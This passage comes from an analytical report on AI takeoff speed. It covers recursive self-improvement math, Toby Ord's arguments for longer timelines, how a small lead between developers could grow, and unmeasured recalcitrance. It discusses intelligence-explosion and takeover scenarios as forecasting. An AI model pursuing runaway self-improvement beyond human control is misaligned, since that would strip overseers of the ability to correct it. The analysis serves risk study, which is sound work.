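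This changes the case of falling recalcitrance worked through earlier, in which the formula diverges after 1.44 years. If each round takes three months and its gain counts only at the end, the same equation gives:

| Time since the start | Capability with three-month rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 years | 5 times |
| 2 years | 24 times |
| 2.5 years | 2,900 times |

Ord argues that a strong feedback loop should normally produce explosive growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. His argument counts more against a takeoff lasting hours than against one lasting a year or two.

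The length of today's training runs makes an overnight takeoff harder but not impossible. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the two months in which six years of progress might fit. But companies could shorten each round of development by improving an existing model after its main training, or by changing only the software around it. A single round could also produce a very large gain, especially if a system passed the human level halfway through training and was far above it by the end.

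### Ord's case for longer timelines

Wiblin (2026) interviewed Toby Ord in July for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. According to the podcast's summary, Ord finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one. His median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, is 2038. His 80 per cent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months.

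Ord gives several reasons for expecting a longer wait. AI keeps mastering new benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one layer of ability remains or ten. Spending on chips can't keep multiplying at its recent rate, and people write little new text each year compared with what already exists. The largest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. An AI learning to run a café has no such check, and might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned how.

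He also doubts that writing code is the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers have to notice which problems matter and invent new kinds of system, and he thinks current AI hasn't shown that it can do this. Anthropic's 64 per cent result is some evidence against him, but it concerns picking a better next step in an existing project, which is much easier than inventing a new approach.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads the same period very differently. Its November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title doesn't include a probability, but 2027 is eleven years before Ord's median for transformative AI.

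Longer timelines don't imply a slow takeoff. Ord suggests that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary. One of these could cause a sudden jump. Bostrom described a similar possibility in 2025, in which a single insight applies to every large model.

### What close competition shows

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed ones by four months. Bostrom thought in early 2026 that any company's lead was only a few months. Both estimates fit the gradual view's prediction that many developers will have similar systems.

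They are weaker evidence about what happens after an explosion begins. Like Bostrom in 2014, Ord thinks a small lead could become very large once the leader accelerates. If a leader that is four months ahead works ten times faster for the next four months, it makes 40 months of progress. Its rival, continuing at the old pace, makes four, so the gap grows from four months to 40.

The rival's position depends on how soon it can automate its own research. If it does so four months after the leader, it may catch up, provided the leader has run short of chips in the meantime. If the leader keeps accelerating, the rival will fall further behind, even though the gap was small in 2026. Data from before the acceleration can't show which will happen.

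### The quantity nobody has measured

The available figures measure different parts of the book's equation, in which progress equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| METR's horizons and Epoch's index | Capability, which reflects both quantities together |
| Researchers, chips and spending on AI agents | Optimization power |
| AI's share of code and research | How much of the optimization power comes from AI |
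| Return to research | Recalcitrance below the human level |
| Extra research effort from a more capable model | How strongly capability feeds back into optimization power |

A steady capability trend can therefore hide large underlying changes. Progress continues at the same pace if effort and the difficulty of improvement both triple in a year, or if neither changes. The two situations would look alike on METR's chart, but they would suggest very different things about what happens if AI suddenly multiplies the effort by a hundred.

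Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" on the feedback from capability to research effort. They got their 9 per cent figure from a survey and a subtraction. AI companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents. They could also run a trial in which randomly chosen research teams get a newer model while the others keep the old one. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so a 15 per cent difference in research output between teams using them would put Anthropic at the threshold.

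Nobody has measured recalcitrance above the human level, and tests on today's systems can't measure it. Estimates of the return to research are based on how people, with growing help from AI, have improved systems that are still below human level in many ways. Takeoff speed depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder beyond that level, and gradual progress since GPT-3 is compatible with either.
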